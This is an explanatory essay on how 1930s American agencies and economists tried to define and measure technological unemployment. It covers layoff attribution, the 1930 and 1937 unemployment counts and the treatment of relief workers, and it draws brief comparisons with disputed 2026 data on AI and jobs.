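# Measuring Technological Unemployment in the 1930s and AI Job Displacement Today

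## The 1930s question and the agencies asked to answer it

Technological unemployment is unemployment that would not exist without a change in production technique. Economists have argued about it since the early factories, but serious attempts to measure it in the United States date from around 1930. Millions of people were then out of work, and nobody could say how many had lost their jobs to machines and how many to the collapse of business. Over the next ten years, federal agencies and private research bodies counted the unemployed, calculated output per worker, inspected plants and traced laid-off workers. They learned a great deal about particular industries but never agreed on a national figure. Researchers studying how artificial intelligence (AI) affects employment have far better statistics but face many of the same difficulties.

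### Kinds of unemployment

A new technique can eliminate a job without putting anyone out of work. Suppose a bottle-making machine lets two people make as many bottles as six glassblowers did before. The machine has displaced four jobs. Displacement means the loss of a job, or of the need for it, because a new technique does the work with less labour. The firm may still keep all six people if it sells enough extra bottles, and a glassblower who has to leave may find other work within a week. A glassblower who lost a job because of the machine and is still looking for work is technologically unemployed.

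Writers of the period used "absorption" to mean the re-employment of displaced labour, but in two senses. Sometimes they meant that the economy had taken on as many workers as it had shed, and sometimes that the people who lost their jobs had found new ones. If a glassblower of fifty-five loses his job and an electrical factory in another state hires four school-leavers, total employment rises but the glassblower is still out of work.

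Ewan Clague, an economist then at Yale University, listed other causes of unemployment in a memorandum that appeared in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report of the Advisory Committee on Employment Statistics* (1931). Seasonal unemployment recurs every year, as when a cannery lays off workers after the harvest. Cyclical unemployment comes from a general fall in spending and output. A steel mill, for example, lays off workers because customers everywhere have stopped ordering. Frictional unemployment arises when workers are not matched with vacancies, so that a bricklayer is out of work in one city while a builder in the next needs bricklayers. Clague's last group covered personal causes such as illness.

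Clague grouped machines with dying industries and factories that moved to another region, under the heading "long-time trend factors". For the purposes of the memorandum, he called unemployment from any of these causes technological unemployment. By that definition, a harness-maker who lost his trade when customers bought cars was technologically unemployed, although nobody had mechanised harness-making. Other investigators used narrower definitions, which is one reason their estimates are hard to compare.

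### Why the question arose

At the start of the 1920s, people worried that American industry would have too few workers. The immigration acts of 1921 and 1924 cut off much of the labour that had dug ditches and mined coal, and some people argued that machines would fill the gap. In 1923 the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private non-profit institute, began to study immigration and the labour supply, and Harry Jerome of the University of Wisconsin took on the part about machinery. In *Mechanization in Industry*, Jerome (1934) described how the subject changed during the study. By the later 1920s there seemed to be a good deal of unemployment even though industry was busy, and people began to wonder whether machines had replaced too many workers.

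The output figures gave them some reason. Jerome cited an estimate by the economist F. C. Mills that output per factory wage earner rose 43 per cent between 1919 and 1929, or 3.8 per cent a year, compared with 1.7 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914. By 1929, 70 workers could make what 100 had made ten years before, so factories had to produce 43 per cent more goods to employ the same number of people. The gains were uneven in mining, where Jerome estimated that output per worker from 1920 to 1929 rose 82 per cent in iron ore, 74 per cent in copper and 20 per cent in soft coal, but fell about 5 per cent in anthracite.

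Employment did not keep pace with output. The advisory committee's report refers to a drop in factory and railway employment after 1921 that people had often tried to explain. Some of that drop may not have been real, since statisticians working on the Federal Reserve Board's index believed that the Bureau's factory figures drifted downward over long periods. But even flat employment was a puzzle when output per worker was growing so fast. History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History* reproduces a *New York Times* headline of February 1928, "March of the machine makes idle hands", from an article in which unemployment at a time of rising production was attributed to labour-saving devices.

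*Technological unemployment* (2019), a chapter in a history of the idea of innovation, traces one of the first uses of the phrase to *Recent Economic Changes in the United States*, which the National Bureau published in 1929 for a committee under Herbert Hoover. The 1929 study found no structural change in the economy of the 1920s, only an acceleration of old trends, but it singled out technological unemployment as a newer problem that deserved continuing attention.

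The Depression then changed what the answer meant for policy. A recovery would bring back jobs lost to the collapse in spending, but if machines had taken the jobs, it might leave many people idle, and the country would have to think harder about retraining, dismissal pay or unemployment insurance. Jerome observed that people who had understated the machine's ill effects in the 1920s now perhaps exaggerated them. The slump also made measurement harder just as demand for it grew. In the winter of 1930–31, Clague called it "foolhardy" to begin a study of long-run causes while seasonal and cyclical unemployment were both so high.

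### The investigators

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Department of Labor, had studied the subject longest. In the 1890s it compared the output of machine methods with that of hand methods used 40 to 50 years earlier. In 1926 and 1927 it published indexes of output per man-hour (one person's work for one hour) in eleven industries. Clague had constructed these indexes, so he knew firsthand what conclusions such figures could support. The Bureau also collected the monthly factory employment returns that most unemployment estimates came to depend on.

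In August 1930 Hoover, by then president, appointed an Advisory Committee on Employment Statistics under Joseph Willits, who directed industrial research at the University of Pennsylvania. At first he wanted only advice on how to collect employment and unemployment figures, but when the members met in October he asked them to consider technological unemployment as well. They brought in Clague to survey what researchers had done and what they still lacked. In its report, dated 9 February 1931, the committee complained that there were few subjects on which people used terms more loosely. The members unanimously agreed that the subject was vital, and they wanted the Bureau to study it permanently. They asked for an extra $200,000 for the coming year to improve the statistics and pay for studies, with $50,000 of it available at once.

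Jerome's book followed in 1934. The National Bureau's staff had gathered material on mechanisation from 1,030 establishments with about 310,000 workers, through visits and by post, and had collected figures on output per hour from another 271 plants. They made most of their factory inspections between 1924 and 1926, so a good part of the book's evidence came from the boom before the Depression. Jerome conceded that much of the information was not fully up to date.

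The Works Progress Administration (WPA), the New Deal agency that gave relief jobs to the unemployed, ran the largest inquiry. In December 1936 it set up the Project on Reemployment Opportunities and Recent Changes in Industrial Techniques, usually called the National Research Project, with David Weintraub as director and Irving Kaplan as associate director. Kaplan explained the plan in *The Research Program of the National Research Project*, a WPA paper for a meeting of Washington statisticians in June 1937. The staff had surveyed more than 700 manufacturing plants and collected the employment histories of more than 20,000 workers, and were tabulating the personnel records of about 400,000 railway employees. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Bureau of Mines, the Department of Agriculture and the National Bureau cooperated.

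Kaplan distrusted the phrase "technological unemployment" and did not think anyone could identify the technologically unemployed among people looking for work. He preferred to ask how a new technique that reduces the labour needed for each unit by a known amount affects the number of units produced. Employment falls for long only when the labour needed per unit falls faster than production grows. Unemployment can rise even when this does not happen, if the number of people seeking work is growing. The Works Progress Administration's *National research project on reemployment opportunities and recent changes in industrial techniques* (1937), the series of the Project's general reports, opened with Weintraub's *Unemployment and Increasing Productivity* and ended in 1940 with a volume by Corrington Gill, who had supervised the Project.

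By then Congress had taken up the matter. In June 1938 it had set up the Temporary National Economic Committee to study the concentration of economic power, with members from both houses and from six departments and agencies. Isador Lubin, the Commissioner of Labor Statistics, represented the Department of Labor; he had traced laid-off workers before he became commissioner. The committee held fifteen days of hearings on technology in April 1940, according to a guide to its work (Temporary National Economic Committee, 1941). Subjects included dial telephone exchanges, continuous steel-rolling mills, clerical machines, the mechanisation of wheat farms, and how to measure the impact of technology.

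### Clague's three approaches

Clague had sorted the existing research into three approaches in 1931, and much of the work of the following decade fits his scheme.

Continuous measurement of productivity means dividing an industry's output by the hours its employees work, month by month or year by year. The inverse is the labour requirement, the hours needed for one unit of output, so an industry that doubles its productivity halves its labour requirement. The Bureau's eleven indexes measured productivity this way, as did a series by Woodlief Thomas, published in 1928, that covered manufacturing, mining and agriculture from 1899 to 1925. Clague had relied on physical quantities, but Thomas used the money value of output, corrected for changes in prices. This let him include industries whose products are hard to count, but it made his results depend on the accuracy of the price index. Clague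 regarded a rising index as a sign of potential displacement, much of which might never lead to unemployment.

A special survey examines one industry, or even one machine, in detail. The Bureau's study of glass compared output per man-hour under hand labour, semi-automatic machinery and fully automatic machinery. Its study of steel gathered figures for every year from 1911 to 1926. Such surveys can show which process replaced which sort of worker, whether women replaced men, and whether the new jobs required more skill or less. The researchers also got to know the managers. Clague considered this a practical advantage because industry would have to help with transfers and retraining.

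Studies of the unemployed themselves start from a layoff. Researchers establish that a technical change or a plant closure caused it, identify the workers, and find out what happened to them. Lubin had followed 750 people in Baltimore, Worcester and Chicago. Robert Myers of the University of Chicago studied more than 500 skilled cutters who had lost their jobs in Chicago's clothing trade, and Clague and a Yale colleague, Professor Couper, studied some 1,200 rubber workers after two Connecticut factories shut in 1929. Clague saw such studies as a reply to economists who held that displaced workers always find jobs in the long run. If the average displaced worker spends six months out of work, and industry keeps displacing people, some technological unemployment exists at any given moment, even if it is temporary for each person.

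### What the statistics left out

All of this required figures that the government did not have. Nobody counted the unemployed every month. The census of April 1930 included a count, and Hoover estimated that an equally accurate one every three months would require a house-to-house canvass of the country, costing perhaps ten or fifteen million dollars a year. Countries with universal unemployment insurance could keep a running count from their registers, but the United States had no such scheme. Between censuses, statisticians adjusted the 1930 count using whatever employment figures they had.

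Those figures were incomplete. In 1920 the federal employment series covered only manufacturing and railways. The Bureau of Labor Statistics added shops, public utilities, coal mining and hotels in 1928 and laundries in late 1930, but it still had no series for construction, restaurants, garages, banks or insurance offices. According to the Bureau's report, workers who left the factories and railways after 1921 might have moved into trades like these, but without records nobody could tell how many had, except by broad estimate. The series added in 1928 and 1930 could not fill this gap for the early 1920s because they had no data from those years.

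Records of hours were even scarcer. When a plant puts everyone on a three-day week, its output per worker falls even though its workforce and technique have not changed. Only data on hours can distinguish a shorter work week from a change in technique. Yet many firms could not supply total hours from their regular books, and the Census of Manufactures had left hours out in 1925 and 1927. Congress had told the Bureau to collect data on hours but had not required companies to report them. The committee advised starting with manufacturing and railways, and proceeding slowly.

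Some of the missing information already existed in other federal offices. When the Bureau's field staff asked iron producers for their annual output of pig iron, the producers kept replying, "Why, you have that—we send it in to Washington every year." One producer counted at least five federal offices that had already asked him for the same numbers. But the agencies seldom combined their records, so the Bureau might hold a firm's employment figures while another department held its production figures.

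The Bureau now publishes an unemployment rate every month, but the figures for November 2026 were still open to dispute. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0 per cent because people had left the labour force. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggested that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment, while CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the stall to interest rates and inflation. The count in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) relies on the reasons employers give for layoffs, whereas an October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab, summarised in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain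 Unclear* (2026), found no clear effect of AI on employment.

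## Why few lost jobs can be assigned a single cause

Even with a perfect record of every layoff, an investigator would have had to decide which ones to attribute to machines. The economists who advised the government disagreed about how to do that, and some doubted that anyone could.

### Machines bought in a boom, layoffs in a slump

Clague explained the difficulty in a memorandum written for Hoover's advisory committee and published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A firm that installs labour-saving machinery while business is growing does not need to lay anyone off, because the extra orders keep everyone busy. When the boom ends and the firm has to economise, it lets the surplus workers go, and their unemployment "appears to be wholly cyclical in its origin".

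An imaginary stove factory employs 100 people, who each make ten stoves a week, and it sells all 1,000. The owner buys machinery that raises output per worker to 12.5 stoves a week. Sales happen to rise to 1,250 at the same time, so the factory still needs 100 people. Two years later sales fall back to 1,000, and the owner lays off 20 workers.

| Period | Stoves sold per week | Workers needed with the old method | Workers needed with the machinery |
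|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 1,000 | 100 | 80 |
| Boom | 1,250 | 125 | 100 |
| Slump | 1,000 | 100 | 80 |

Someone who visits during the slump will learn that orders and the workforce have both dropped by a fifth, which looks like an ordinary cyclical layoff. Someone who compares the slump with the year before the boom will find the same sales and 20 fewer workers, and will blame the machinery. Both have a case, because the factory would have 20 more jobs if sales had held up, or if the owner had never bought the machinery. An investigator who worked out the loss from each cause separately and added the results would get 40 lost jobs, twice the actual number. Dividing the 20 between the two causes requires a rule that the factory's books don't provide.

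Counting layoffs doesn't help assign a cause either. With the old method, the factory would have hired 25 people in the boom and dismissed 25 in the slump, so the machinery made the layoff smaller even though it left fewer people in work.

Clague added that a machine might cause job losses far away or in another industry. A growing firm with the latest equipment may be hiring while a competitor that has not bought a machine in years goes under, and the closure will look like a financial failure. Other causes also overlap. When a car plant laid men off in December 1930, the reason could have been the usual year-end lull or the Depression, and Clague suspected that the employers could not have said which mattered more. A factory that wants to become more efficient will probably dismiss its slowest workers first. They then have trouble finding work and may come to blame their own failings.

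This is why Clague advised against beginning a study in the Depression, when the investigator would first have had to separate out all the other causes. In *The Effects of Mechanization*, a chapter of his book, Jerome (1934) regretted that nobody had counted the unemployed near the peak of the late 1920s. By the April 1930 census, the slump had begun to hide whatever part machines had played. But a survey of the unemployed at the peak would have found nobody from the stove factory, which has new machinery but no layoffs during the boom. An investigator would have to follow the same firms through both the boom and the slump.

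### Kaplan's coal mine

Kaplan had far more data than Clague and was more pessimistic. In his 1937 paper for the Works Progress Administration, he described a coal mine that replaces hand loading with a loading machine. The company keeps some of the hand-loaders to work with the machine and dismisses the rest. The dismissed men are easy to count, and it seems natural to say that the machine displaced them and left them technologically unemployed.

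Kaplan then supposed instead that the company had to mechanise or close, because a rival mine with better natural conditions could undercut it using hand labour. In that case, the men who stay owe their jobs to the machine. The rival's coal is less suited to mechanical loading, so once the first mine has cut its costs, the rival may lose trade and dismiss men who have never worked near a loading machine. The competition might also come from another fuel, in which case some of the jobs at stake are outside coal mining.

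Kaplan gave no figures, but invented ones show how the machine's effect on jobs depends on the rival mine. Suppose each mine employs 100 hand-loaders, and the machine lets the first mine produce as much as before with 60, so the two mines together employ 160. Suppose also that the first mine would have closed without the machine. If the rival had then taken all its trade, the rival would have needed 200 loaders, so the machine eliminated 40 jobs. If the rival had taken half the trade and oil the other half, the rival would have needed only 150, so the machine saved ten jobs in coal. In both cases, an observer at the first mine would see the same 40 men leave.

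In another version, the mine has already shut, and the company brings in the machine to reopen it. The new crew differs from the old one, and no layoff coincides with the machine's arrival, so nobody can say which men it displaced. Or the mine raises its output when the machine arrives and cuts back later, which is Clague's lag. The investigator would then have to find out whether the machine had reduced employment at all before asking who had lost a job to it.

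Finally, Kaplan imagined that someone had settled all these questions and identified nine displaced men. Two stay with the company, though one replaces another worker, whom the company lays off. One finds a job at a new firm and one at an old firm. One opens a grocery store, one peddles shoelaces, one falls ill and one goes on holiday. The ninth is looking for work.

Only the ninth is clearly technologically unemployed. The count rises to two if it includes the worker who was displaced by one of the nine, although the machine did not do that worker's job. It rises to three if the shoelace peddler is really out of work and just getting by. The sick man might also count, depending on whether he would be looking for a job if he were healthy.

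This is why Kaplan thought that nobody could pick out the technologically unemployed. For few people looking for work was it clear what had caused their unemployment. He also believed that the attempt would distort the subject. A study confined to clear cases might make the problem look smaller, "perhaps to the point of extinction", because so few cases are clear. It would also encourage people to see a contest between machines and men, when the number of workers an industry needed also depended heavily on competition and total production.

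### Estimating a total without labelling anyone

Kaplan's argument is convincing about individuals, but it does not rule out estimating a total. Doctors usually cannot say whether smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer, but they can estimate how many cases smoking causes by comparing smokers with similar people who do not smoke.

The same reasoning works for mines if some mechanise and similar ones do not. The mines without machines are a comparison group, which indicates what would have happened to the others without mechanisation. Suppose ten mines install loading machines and ten do not, each group starts with 1,000 loaders, and a slump follows. The mechanised mines end up with 600 loaders and the others with 800. Both groups went through the slump, so the difference of 200 is an estimate of the jobs lost to the machines, made without having to establish why each miner lost his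 job.

This method also works despite Clague's lag. If a second stove factory had kept the old production method and had the same sales, it would have employed 125 people during the boom while the first employed 100, so an investigator could have seen the gap before the first layoff.

Kaplan's rival mine is a serious problem for such comparisons, however. If the mechanised mines undercut the others, machines also caused some of the 200 job losses in the comparison group. Suppose they caused 100 of them. Without any machines, each set of mines would have kept 900 loaders, for a total of 1,800, but only 1,400 remain. Machines therefore eliminated 400 jobs, and the comparison detects only half of them. Jerome explained that one plant can install a labour-saving device and keep its whole crew by taking market share from others, but all the plants in an industry cannot do so unless the market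 grows.

The choice between mechanising and closing can produce an error in the opposite direction. If the mines that bought loaders were the ones in most trouble, they would have laid off men anyway, and the comparison will overstate the job losses caused by the machines. So an investigator needs to know how the mines were doing beforehand and how closely they competed. Where they competed closely, comparing whole districts would be safer.

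Even a good comparison gives a limited answer. An estimate of 200 means that 200 more men would have had jobs at these mines, in the same slump, without the machines. A recovery might have saved some of the same jobs, just as higher sales would have saved the 20 at the stove factory. To turn the estimated number of jobs into a number of unemployed people, the investigator has to find out how many of the men found other work, and how quickly.

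### Would displaced workers find other jobs?

Economists had argued about this last question for more than a century. Gourvitch's 252-page *Survey of economic theory on technological change and employment* (1940) reviewed their theories for the National Research Project.

Paul Douglas of the University of Chicago was among the optimists. In an article of August 1930, which Clague summarised in his memorandum, he argued that strictly speaking there was no such thing as technological unemployment. When a machine reduces labour costs, the manufacturer can cut prices, which leaves customers with money to spend on other things, or keep prices the same, which gives the owners larger profits to spend or invest. If a shoe factory cuts its costs by $1,000 a week, that frees $1,000 a week for, say, cinema tickets and car repairs. Douglas held that this spending creates equivalent jobs in other industries.

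Douglas accepted that people might be out of work in the meantime. He and Aaron Director wrote a book on unemployment in 1931, which the economist Hans Neisser criticised in a 1942 article. EconoSpeak's blog post *The 'Technology' Trap* (2014) reproduces the opening of that article. According to Neisser, Douglas and Director used "temporary" technological unemployment to mean unemployment that occurs while competition takes effect, customers change what they buy, and workers move between industries. He says they denied only that any unemployment would remain after that.

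Clague, however, pointed out that continuing displacement keeps some people out of work at any moment. Their number is roughly the number displaced each year multiplied by the average time, in years, they take to find another job. If machines displaced 400,000 people a year (an invented figure) and each was out of work for six months, 200,000 would be unemployed at any given time.

Jerome took much the same position. He was not convinced that machines created an ever larger body of permanently unemployed people, since jobs in distribution and services had grown while factories and railways stagnated. But he thought there was a pool of unemployed people whose members constantly changed, and that faster displacement probably made it larger. He cited an estimate by David Weintraub, later director of the National Research Project, that manufacturing in the 1920s took about a year and a half to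 absorb displaced labour when no recession interfered, meaning the time needed to employ the same number of workers, though not necessarily the same people. At the invented figure of 400,000 workers displaced a year, this delay would mean a standing shortage of 600,000 jobs.

Some evidence suggested that displacement had sped up. F. C. Mills calculated how many factory workers had left industries with shrinking employment, and Jerome reported his results. Between 1923 and 1929, the net loss averaged 49 workers per thousand in each two-year period. Before the First World War, it had averaged 21 per thousand in each five-year period. The shorter interval probably accounts for part of the increase, because an industry that shrinks and then recovers within five years shows no loss. The figures also include people who died or resigned.

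In *Institutional Frictions and Technological Unemployment*, Alvin Hansen (1931) argued that the purchasing-power theory contained a fallacy, and that displaced workers would find new jobs only in certain circumstances. His main concern was wages. A new machine makes it cheaper to do without labour, so employers will take on the displaced workers only if wages adjust. According to Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, Hansen wrote in 1932 that sufficiently flexible wages would make technological unemployment impossible. In his view, unemployment came from the time wages and other earnings took to catch up with changes in productivity. Jerome understood him to mean that the adjustment would be slow and, under some conditions, might fail.

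On this view a displaced worker is unemployed both because of the machine and because wages did not adjust, so one lost job again has two causes. Hansen also thought that technological unemployment would become more serious if governments smoothed out booms and slumps, because displaced workers found their new jobs during booms.

Sumner Slichter, an economist who advised the 1930 committee, changed his mind at least twice. In a February 1928 article in the *New Republic*, he argued that technical progress had created a lasting problem, which violent business cycles had previously obscured. Küsters and Schneider think the article probably contains the first use of "technological unemployment". By 1929, according to Katselidis, Vouldis and Michaelides (2010) in *Sumner Slichter and Emil Lederer*, he thought instead that farms, factories, railways and mines were not adding workers because the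 public was reluctant to spend more on what they produced. Clague reported that Slichter considered shifts in demand a far more potent cause of unemployment than labour-saving machinery. In 1932 Slichter again put labour-saving inventions first, and held that wages fell too slowly for displaced workers to find work.

His 1929 article makes a causal point that holds whichever of these views is right. When sales are weak, employers look for ways to cut costs, such as buying labour-saving machinery. Low interest rates and wages that are high relative to equipment prices also encourage them to buy it. Weak demand can therefore lead employers to install machines that replace workers. Clague would have counted these workers as technologically unemployed in any case, since his definition included declining industries. But the role of demand mattered a great deal to anyone who, like Slichter, wanted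 to know whether demand or machinery was to blame.

Joseph Schumpeter rejected the distinction between cyclical and technological unemployment. In *Business Cycles* (1939), which Küsters and Schneider discuss, he argued that innovation drives booms and slumps, so "cyclical unemployment is technological unemployment". If he was right, there is little reason to attribute some job losses of the 1930s to machines and others to the Depression.

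Douglas and Director had reasoned that there cannot be a general glut of labour because there cannot be a general glut of goods. Neisser, in the article that EconoSpeak reproduces, saw little merit in this purchasing-power argument. He noted that most classical economists had not adopted an earlier version of it, because they held that the demand for labour depended on the capital available to pay wages, not on the demand for goods. He saw little merit in their theory either. He thought a later theory, which ruled out technological unemployment only once every price, wage and firm had fully adjusted, was better founded but still gave no clear answer. He concluded that economists could not justify flatly denying that permanent technological unemployment was possible.

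He also believed that popular opinion "vastly exaggerates" the amount of technological unemployment. His belief deserves less weight because it came from preliminary investigations that he did not present. His advice on method is more useful. He wrote that nobody could prove or disprove the theory by pointing to the unemployment figures, any more than one could refute the law of gravity by observing that very few people are falling towards the centre of the earth. In his view, an investigator had to hold constant the other factors that were not themselves results of technological unemployment. Using a comparison group is one way to do this.

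No measurement settled the dispute. The historian Gregory Woirol, whom EconoSpeak also quotes, found that by the late 1940s the economists who still wrote about the theory agreed that displaced workers were not automatically guaranteed new jobs. By then the war had brought full employment, and Keynesian economists had ideas about how to maintain it. Most economists stopped worrying, and by the early 1950s the profession was about as confident as it had been in the late 1920s.

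### A term without an agreed meaning

Economists in the 1930s often used "technological unemployment" to mean different things when they argued about it, and economists still do. Küsters and Schneider searched twelve leading economics journals for the term and found 133 relevant articles. Of these, 85 do not define it, and most of the definitions in the other 48 are only a few words long. Ninety-five articles do not indicate how long such unemployment lasts, 30 treat it only as temporary, three treat it only as permanent, and five discuss both possibilities. Half the articles do not specify whether the term refers to the whole economy, an industry or occupation, or individual workers.

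Ninety-seven articles treat technological unemployment as possible, and only four reject it. Küsters and Schneider suspect that part of this agreement rests on misunderstanding, because the same facts can confirm or refute the claim. Suppose a machine puts 10,000 cigar makers out of work, and shops and garages take on 10,000 other people. An economist thinking of the cigar makers will say that technological unemployment has occurred, while one thinking of the national unemployment rate will say that it has not. If the cigar makers all find jobs within a year, an economist who reserves the term for permanent unemployment will also say that it has not.

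Küsters and Schneider propose that writers specify the scale and duration of technological unemployment each time. Kaplan's ninth man would be a case of individual technological unemployment. If hand-loaders across the country lost their work, the unemployment would be occupational, and it would be aggregate only if the national unemployment rate rose as a result. If AI permanently reduced the total demand for labour, the two would call the result "permanent aggregate technological unemployment".

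These labels would clear up much confusion, but they would not have helped Clague with a case like the stove factory. The proposed definition still covers only unemployment "caused by" a new technique, so anyone applying it must first work out how many people would have had jobs without that technique.

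## Counting the unemployed

To calculate the share of unemployment caused by machines, an investigator must know how many people are unemployed, and for most of the interwar period nobody did. *Origins of the Unemployment Rate*, Card's short history of the statistic, reports that estimates at the height of the 1921 recession ranged from 3.5 to 5.5 million. If machines had put 500,000 of these people out of work, the share would have been 14 per cent on the low estimate and 9 per cent on the high one.

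The Census Bureau asked about unemployment in every census from 1880 to 1910 but dropped the questions in 1920, just as a recession was beginning.

### The census of April 1930

The Census Bureau resumed asking about unemployment in 1930. Its enumerators first established whether each person was a "gainful worker", meaning someone with a usual occupation that brought in money. They asked gainful workers whether they had been at work the day before. They asked those who had not whether they were able to work, whether they were looking for a job, how long they had been idle and why.

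The Bureau sorted the answers into classes. Class A covered people who had no job, were able to work and were looking for work. Class B covered people on layoff without pay who had a job to go back to and were not looking for another. Time reported a first official count of 2,508,151 for Class A. The final figure was about 2.4 million, with another 760,000 in Class B. Card puts the two classes at 5.0 and 1.6 per cent of gainful workers.

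Adding Class B raises the total by nearly a third, so it mattered whether a layoff was really temporary. A man waiting for a recall that never came would have been in the wrong class. Critics at the time doubted the answers about reasons for idleness, which the Bureau had used to identify Class B. Mary van Kleeck, who chaired a committee on labour statistics, also complained that the census had no information on part-time workers who wanted more hours. The Census Bureau's *1930 Census* volumes give the unemployed by place, sex, length of idleness and reason, but the individual forms have disappeared, so later researchers have only the tables the Bureau printed.

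Many politicians thought the total was too low, and business was getting worse. Congress ordered a special census of unemployment for January 1931, which the Bureau took in 21 cities using the same questions. In those cities, Class A rose from 8.2 per cent of gainful workers in April 1930 to 20.4 per cent in January 1931, while Class B rose only from 1.5 to 1.8 per cent.

Extending the count from 21 cities to the whole country required an assumption. Applying the cities' January rate to all of the country's nearly 49 million gainful workers gives almost ten million in Class A. But the cities had started with much higher unemployment than the rest of the country. If Class A had grown everywhere in the same proportion as in the cities, the national figure would have been about six million. The difference of four million was larger than the entire count of April 1930.

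### Carrying the count forward

The Bureau of Labor Statistics report of 1931 names two weak points in updating a census count with employment indexes: how the original count defined unemployment and which industries the indexes include.

Suppose a census finds three million people unemployed. Over the next year, the factories and railways that report their employment to the government cut one million jobs, while garages and restaurants, which do not report, add 400,000. If the number of people who want work stays the same, unemployment is now 3.6 million, but a statistician who relies on indexes built from those reports will estimate four million.

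This error was especially a problem for studies of mechanization, because a statistician who missed the 400,000 new jobs would overstate unemployment and might also conclude that displaced workers had no new jobs to move into. A similar problem arose within the industries the indexes did cover, because a fixed list of reporting firms leaves out new firms that replace old ones.

The samples were large by the standards of the time. In November 1930, more than 14,000 factories sent in returns covering about three million workers, some 40 per cent of all factory wage earners. But all the federal series together covered only about 6.15 million employees, roughly one gainful worker in eight. Statisticians also had to guess how many young people had started looking for work since the census and how many older people had stopped.

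### The registration of 1937

In 1937, seven years after the last census, Congress was spending heavily on relief but had "no reliable yardstick" for judging how much was needed, according to the Census Bureau's *The 1937 Census of Partial Employment, Unemployment, and Occupations*. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge Jr. proposed a door-to-door census for $20 million, according to *Time*, and the columnist Hugh Johnson wanted compulsory registration, like the wartime draft. Congress appropriated $5 million and left the method to the administration. President Roosevelt put John Biggers, the head of a glass company, in charge. That November, mail carriers were to deliver a 14-question card to each of the country's 31 million homes, and the unemployed could choose whether to fill it in.

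Statisticians at the Census Bureau expected trouble with a voluntary count and obtained money to check it. They sorted the country's postal routes into groups of similar routes and picked some at random from within the groups. The carriers on these routes then returned to interview the families to whom they had delivered cards. Gallup puts the sample at 2 per cent of households. The sample left out homes not served by a mail carrier, where about 18 per cent of the population lived.

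Biggers reported that about 7.8 million people had registered as out of work, including those on relief projects. The check implied a total of about 10.9 million, so more than a quarter of the unemployed had not registered.

In the check, 20.2 per cent of the labour force aged 15 to 74 was unemployed, plus or minus 0.9 points, and another 10.2 per cent had some work but wanted more. Gallup's unemployment figure of 11.8 per cent comes from the same survey but is a share of all residents of those ages, including people who neither had nor wanted a job.

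The statisticians could state a margin of error because they had chosen the routes at random. Random selection let them calculate how far the sample was likely to differ from the whole population. This calculation is impossible when people decide for themselves whether to be counted, and delivering more cards would not have changed that. There was also independent evidence that the check was accurate, since its estimate of the number of people on relief projects was very close to the number in the Works Progress Administration's records.

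Card describes the survey as the Census Bureau's first scientifically designed national sample, and its report as the Bureau's first to include margins of error. The results came out in January 1938, a month after the interviews. Postal carriers had produced an accurate count by visiting about one house in fifty, although Hoover had said in 1930 that this would require visiting every house in the country.

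### From gainful workers to the labour force

The check also changed the definition of unemployment. In 1930 enumerators asked only people with a usual occupation whether they were looking for work. This left out school-leavers who had never held a job and housewives who began seeking work after their husbands lost theirs. In 1937 the carriers asked what each person had done in the past week. People who had worked counted as employed, and those who had not counted as unemployed if they wanted work, were able to do it and were actively looking. These two groups made up the labour force.

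Researchers at the Works Progress Administration turned this into a monthly survey, which began in 64 counties in December 1939. A few months later, the 1940 census asked the whole population similar questions. Both showed about 45 million people in work, but the survey showed more unemployed. A panel from several agencies concluded that the survey was probably more accurate, even though its sample was tiny compared with the census.

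The economist Clarence Long disliked the new measure and wrote in 1942 that it probably owed more to "statistical expediency" than to economic theory. An international conference of labour statisticians nevertheless adopted the same approach in 1947, and Long later relied on the survey himself. He wrote in *Statistical Measures of the Labor Force* that interviewers were by then visiting between 20,000 and 35,000 households a month.

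The original survey counted people as unemployed if they had stopped looking because they believed there was no work. In 1945 the Census Bureau, which had taken over the survey in 1942, dropped the question that identified them. Since then, a weaver who loses a job to a machine, searches for a year and gives up has been counted as outside the labour force, not as unemployed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in selected labor force indicators with a statistical significance test* (2026), a table for October 2026, lists 448,000 such discouraged workers separately from the 7.07 million unemployed. A technology that led people to stop looking for work could therefore lower the unemployment rate.

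### Were relief workers unemployed?

Both the 1937 check and the standard annual estimates for the 1930s count people working on federal relief projects as unemployed. In 1936 this applied to more than 3.5 million people, most of them in construction. Darby (1975), in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, called counting them this way a major conceptual error.

Michael Darby argued that federal relief workers had jobs. They worked 24 to 40 hours a week at competitive wages, though over a year they earned only about half as much as the average full-time employee. They had also stopped looking for other work, and the modern definition of unemployment requires an active search. He made an exception for the local work relief of the early 1930s, which usually offered a few hours a week and left people time to search. Counting the federal workers as employed lowers estimated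 unemployment between 1934 and 1941 by 2 to 3.5 million people, or about four to seven percentage points. It also makes the recovery look much faster. Darby estimated that the standard figures show only about half of the true fall in unemployment from 1932 to 1936.

Stanley Lebergott, who compiled the series, defended the standard treatment, which counts people with made work or emergency jobs as unemployed. In a passage Darby quotes, he wrote that Americans were "concerned with measuring lack of regular work", and he contrasted this with Germany, which in the 1930s had classed people in labour camps as employed. Darby found the comparison forced. He traced the American practice to the National Industrial Conference Board, a business research group whose early estimates were meant to show how many jobs the country would have to create to get back to normal.

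Darby's count is better for judging how many people were searching for work, but Lebergott's is better for studying displacement by machines. If a glassblower loses his job to a bottle-making machine and then spends two years building roads for the Works Progress Administration, he still has not found a new job in industry. Counting him as employed, as Darby does, would hide the displacement.

Counting relief workers as unemployed also changes any estimate of the share of unemployment caused by machines. In the 1937 check, the unemployment rate is 20.2 per cent with relief workers, as Lebergott defines it, and 16.4 per cent without them, as Darby does. If machines had put 4 per cent of the labour force out of work, and none of these people were on relief projects, machines would account for a fifth of unemployment on Lebergott's definition and almost a quarter on Darby's.

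### The household survey in 2025 and 2026

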